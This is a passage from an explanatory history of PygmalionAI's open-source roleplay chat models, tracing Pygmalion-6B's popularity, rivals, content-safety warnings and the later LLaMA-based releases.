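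The developers' chat screen included a remedy for loops, called the repetition penalty. The probability of each possible next token comes from a raw score. In its usual form, the penalty divides a positive score by a fixed number if the token is already in the text. A score of 12 falls to about 11.4 at the default penalty of 1.05, and to 10 at 1.2. Probability rises exponentially with the score, and the screen's default temperature of 0.5, which makes output more predictable, doubles the gap between scores. The token's odds therefore fall about threefold at 1.05 and about 55-fold at 1.2.

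PygmalionAI warned that a repetition penalty above 1.2 "breaks 6B models". This is probably because a strong penalty also suppresses words that normal writing has to reuse, such as "the" and the character's name. The penalty could hide mild repetition, but it could not remove the cause from the model.

The 350M's training data included sexual material, but PygmalionAI told users that harmless input would usually produce harmless output. On the model cards for the 1.3B and the 6B, it warned more firmly that the models "will" produce X-rated content "under certain circumstances", which it did not specify. It also repeated the 350M's warning about minors on both cards.

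Some of the risk came from the base model, GPT-J. EleutherAI had trained it on text that included profanity and lewd language, and warned that it could produce offensive output without notice. EleutherAI advised against using GPT-J without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and recommended that a person check the output before anyone else saw it. Pygmalion's developers fine-tuned the model, but in a private chat no one checked the replies before the user, who might be a child, saw them.

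The downloaded files could not check a user's age, and the developers' chat screen did not ask for it. Agnaistic, the site the developers later recommended, did not require an account. Withdrawing the models from Hugging Face would not have helped much, because people had already made their own copies and could upload them under new names without the warning.

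## Why did Pygmalion-6B become the standard open roleplay model?

Nobody surveyed which open models people used for roleplay in early 2023, so the evidence that Pygmalion-6B was the usual choice is indirect. There is good evidence that it was the best-known open roleplay model of its time, but only rough evidence of how many people used it.

### Signs of popularity

The earliest download figure comes from Bitsy's Hugging Face thread, *Any plans for higher parameter models?*, where a user told 11b that the model had 23,000 downloads "so far". The comment is probably from the first months of 2023, since 11b was still promising new versions of the 6B. Hugging Face shows downloads for the past month, so the total may have been higher. But the figure may also overstate regular use, because someone who ran the model on Colab might download it again for every session, and others surely tried it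 once and gave up. McKeag's July figure of hundreds of thousands of downloads a month has the same problem.

Likes are a little more reliable, because each account can like a model only once. In Hugging Face's list of models built on GPT-J, Pygmalion-6B had 725 likes, compared with 310 for Dolly, from the software company Databricks, and 302 for GPT-JT, from the AI company Together. Only GPT-J had clearly more, at 1,390. The list leaves out models built on anything else.

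Hobbyists also mixed the 6B into models of their own. A merge averages the matching parameters of two models with the same structure, with no further training. *Skegma GPTJ* is half Pygmalion-6B and half Skein, an adventure model by the developers of KoboldAI. Half of *Javalion-GPTJ* is that mixture and the other half comes from two more KoboldAI models, so Pygmalion makes up a quarter of it. The people who made these merges evidently thought Pygmalion worth including, though they may also have felt that it lacked something. Merging takes little work, so a handful of merges is weak evidence of how many people used Pygmalion.

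Some businesses used Pygmalion-6B too. 11b said companies were charging for the group's models but did not name them. One documented business user is Chai Research, which runs a commercial chatbot app. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models on the app's users, with Pygmalion-6B as the baseline. Companies could try a free model at little cost, but Chai served this one to its users for a month.

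In September 2023, PygmalionAI wrote that the community considered the 6B to have the most "soul", a word users applied to creative and expressive writing. By then the model was eight months old and stronger ones were available, so some of the affection was probably real. But the developers were describing their own followers, in an announcement for new models trained partly on the same chats. They also didn't make clear whether the community was comparing the 6B with all roleplay models or only with other Pygmalions.

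### What its rivals also had

KoboldAI's models are the most useful comparison because any advantage they shared with Pygmalion can't explain why roleplayers chose Pygmalion over them. KoboldAI had fine-tuned several versions of GPT-J for fiction, including Janeway and Skein. It uploaded *GPT-J-6B-Janeway* (2022) on 27 February 2022, more than ten months before Pygmalion-6B.

One such advantage was size. The 6B could run on a strong home graphics card or a free Colab notebook, which explains why people did not use much larger models. 11b had considered a 20B model from Google's Flan family, but many of his users could not have run it. He also told people asking for a 13B Pygmalion that he lacked the computing power to train one. However, KoboldAI's GPT-J models were the same size as Pygmalion-6B and needed the same hardware.

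They also worked with the same programs. KoboldAI's software could run a model as a novelist, a text adventure or a chatbot, and Pygmalion's users could start using it immediately. In sweetamino's thread, 11b said he rejected the smaller Flan-T5 models that users recommended because their context window was too short for long chats and their design did not work with KoboldAI or Oobabooga's program. Even GPT-J did not work perfectly with KoboldAI. After 11b set the 6B to open in KoboldAI's chat mode, PygmalionAI reversed the change until fixes reached the program's stable version.

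At least one company, Chai, was also familiar with GPT-J. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested the methods from *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* on a GPT-J model in Chai's app, so Chai could probably add Pygmalion-6B without much new engineering.

The licence mattered for the merges and the paid services because it let people modify Pygmalion-6B, share it and charge for it. But KoboldAI released Skein under the Apache 2.0 licence and Janeway under the MIT licence, which both impose fewer restrictions than Pygmalion's.

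Any model that people ran on their own computers was free of Character.AI's filter, so the lack of a filter was a reason to leave Character.AI but not to choose Pygmalion over other local models. Pygmalion's origins may have mattered more. Its developers came from forums where people discussed Character.AI, so someone leaving the site was likely to hear of Pygmalion first. The developers also built a chat interface that could import characters from Character.AI.

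### Character chats and missing competitors

Training data is the clearest difference between Pygmalion and KoboldAI's models. KoboldAI's *Model Card for GPT-J-6B-Skein* describes a model for writing stories, including interactive fiction in which the player types an action beginning with "> You", such as opening a cellar door, and the model narrates what happens. People could also use Skein as a chatbot, but it had to pick up the chat format from the prompt. PygmalionAI had trained the 6B on conversations in which a named character answers a user, which is what most roleplayers wanted.

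One user in Bitsy's thread argued that Pygmalion talked much better than the general models OPT and BLOOM because it was trained on chat data. The user had asked several models the same questions in plain conversation. Pygmalion answered them, while the others mostly gave variations of "I don't know". The user didn't save the other models' answers, so nobody can check the comparison. OPT and BLOOM were also base models without chat training, so almost any model fine-tuned on conversation might have beaten them.

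Chai ran a much larger test, in which Lu and colleagues gave separate groups of new users different models and measured how many came back and how long they spent chatting over 30 days. They give the group size as at least 10,000 people in one part of the paper and 5,000 in another. One competitor was Vicuna 13B, an assistant model built on Meta's LLaMA and more than twice Pygmalion's size. The two held users' attention about equally well. Fewer Vicuna users came back at first, but their numbers fell more slowly. Users spent more time chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 than with either model, and more still with a system that picked Pygmalion, Vicuna or Chai's own 6B model at random for each reply.

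This was a respectable result for an old 6B model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the Character.AI chats. Chai had trained all three small models further on conversation, and it used another model to score possible replies and discard the worse ones. The file name of Chai's own 6B model includes "sft_pyg", so Chai may have built that model from Pygmalion too.

Anyone hoping to compete in early 2023 needed their own data. Gosling and Dale wrote that good dialogue data was scarce when they began collecting it in December 2022. Large sets of everyday conversation, film lines and subtitles existed, but they had short exchanges and usually no character descriptions. Newcomers also could not easily copy 11b's approach once his userscript had stopped working.

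c1-6B and its successor, convo-6B, were possible rivals to Pygmalion-6B. They were the GPT-J chat models that Merry had said were withdrawn over privacy. Merry had no connection to PygmalionAI, and the comment doesn't establish whether the models were withdrawn before Pygmalion-6B came out. PygmalionAI withheld its own chats but left its models online. This reduced the privacy risk but didn't remove it, because a language model can sometimes repeat passages it has memorised.

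ConvoGPT, the conversational model from which PygmalionAI started, was also available. But hakurei's page for the model had almost no description, whereas PygmalionAI offered a guide, a notebook and a ready-made chat screen. A beginner looking for a free character chatbot therefore had few other options than Pygmalion-6B.

In spring 2023, RazielAU complained that people could have a really good language model or one trained for roleplay but "not both". RazielAU listed FLAN-T5, OPT, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA as better foundations than GPT-J. The complaint suggests that roleplayers put up with GPT-J because they had no alternative.

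Later recollections support part of that. In rufus's thread, a user who took up language models as a hobby partly because of Pygmalion-6B remembered spending days rewriting character descriptions so that the model would understand them. It could barely follow narration, and the user had to keep repeating that the characters were still sitting at the kitchen table. Pygmalion-6B could still have been the best free model for roleplay despite these faults.

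11b disputed most of RazielAU's list. He thought there were better models than BLOOM at each size, and he objected to OPT's licence and Flan's design. He did not criticise LLaMA's quality, but there was a legal obstacle to using it.

### LLaMA and Pygmalion-7B

Meta gave LLaMA to selected researchers in late February 2023, and someone leaked the weights in early March, according to Weiss and Sternlicht. The developer of Allie, an uncensored chatbot, told them the jump from earlier open models was "huge". Part of the reason was that Meta had trained the 7B version on about a trillion tokens, roughly two and a half times as many as GPT-J, so a hobbyist could get a much better base model at nearly the same size.

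PygmalionAI could not simply fine-tune LLaMA and publish the result, because Meta's licence did not allow others to distribute the weights. 11b gave this reason in April for not releasing a LLaMA fine-tune. In the same discussion, RazielAU pointed out that other projects were publishing only the differences from Meta's weights. PygmalionAI released Pygmalion-7B in a similar form on 29 April, six days after 11b closed the discussion.

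The developers combined the fine-tuned file with Meta's original using XOR, an operation that compares two files bit by bit and writes 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the fine-tuned file contains 1010 and Meta's original contains 0110, the published file contains 1100. Applying XOR to 1100 and 0110 gives back 1010. The published file is therefore unusable on its own, but anyone with Meta's file can use it to recover the fine-tuned model exactly.

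This was a lot to ask of people who wanted to chat with fictional characters. For the larger version, PygmalionAI told users in *Pygmalion 13B* to request the original weights from Meta, convert them to another format and then run a script. Gosling later added emphasis to the 7B's warning that PygmalionAI's files did not work by themselves, presumably because people had tried to use them that way. Other users soon removed the obstacle by uploading complete copies.

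Pygmalion-7B used the same input format as the 6B, so existing chat programs could run it with the old characters. Its benchmark scores, listed on Neko-Institute-of-Science's page, were much better.

| Test | Pygmalion-6B | Pygmalion-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 40.53 | 51.37 |
| HellaSwag | 67.47 | 77.81 |
| MMLU | 25.73 | 35.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.53 | 34.54 |
| Winogrande | 62.51 | 72.22 |
| GSM8K | 2.05 | 4.62 |

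The 7B gained about ten points on four of the six tests. PygmalionAI had trained it on a subset of the data from a late version of the 6B, so most of the gain probably came from LLaMA.

Readers disagreed about Pygmalion-7B's writing. Runpod's *Pygmalion-7b from PygmalionAI has been released, and it's amazing* says the two new 7B models "clearly wipe the floor with 6b". But one of the 6B's three sample replies opens with the same 34 words as one of Pygmalion-7B's, which is unlikely to be chance. The reviewer may have mixed up the samples or had one model continue the other's reply, and either would make the comparison less useful. A few months later, rufus called the 7B an "underwhelming successor".

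The other new model, Metharme 7B, was trained to follow instructions. PygmalionAI reported that people found many of its replies "soulless" and that it sometimes refused to roleplay. The developers blamed badly cleaned training data and thought that text generated by OpenAI's models had made roleplay models less creative. If they were right, a better base model could not make up for unsuitable training examples. That supports the view that the 6B owed much of its appeal to the chats it was trained on, although the evidence is again the developers' reading of user opinion.

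11b uploaded a 13B version on 18 May, according to PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-13b* (2023), and Alpin closed Bitsy's old request for a larger model. By then anyone could build on Meta's LLaMA. Eight founders of uncensored chatbot services, including Chub and Janitor AI, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models.

### After 11b

11b took leave for personal reasons in 2023 and did not return. PygmalionAI called him the most capable person on the team in its September announcement and said the others had needed time to learn his work. Alpin and Gosling, now the lead developers, released Pygmalion-2 in 7B and 13B sizes that month. They built it on Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 432 million tokens, about nine times the number used to fine-tune the 6B. Almost a quarter of the tokens came from roleplay forums, and the developers reused the early Character.AI logs to bring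 back the 6B's "soul".

But the group no longer set the standard. It merged the 13B with MythoMax, a popular roleplay model by another developer, to make Mythalion. One user in rufus's thread found Mythalion and Pygmalion-2 more eloquent than MythoMax, but too prone to writing "novels instead of a dialogue" and repeating sentences. That user had found it easier to get good results from MythoMax.

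PygmalionAI's latest named release is *Pygmalion-3 12B*, built on Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral. It came out with a second model, *Eleusis-12B*, which a hosting service dates to 27 January 2025. Judging by file names on their test account, PygTesting, the developers had also tried the Pygmalion-3 data on a 72B model in September 2024. Gosling uploaded more experiments there after Eleusis came out, but none has become a new Pygmalion model.

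It is unclear whether many people still use the 6B in 2026. A copy of Hugging Face's GPT-J list stored in April 2026 shows 2,740 downloads a month for the model, at most a few per cent of McKeag's figure for July 2023. But the list's figures are probably from 2024, because it shows 725 likes, fewer than the 744 on the model's own page in March 2025. In mid-2025, PygmalionAI advertised more than 101,200 users on its chat site and a choice of in-house and other models, but did not name the 6B among them.
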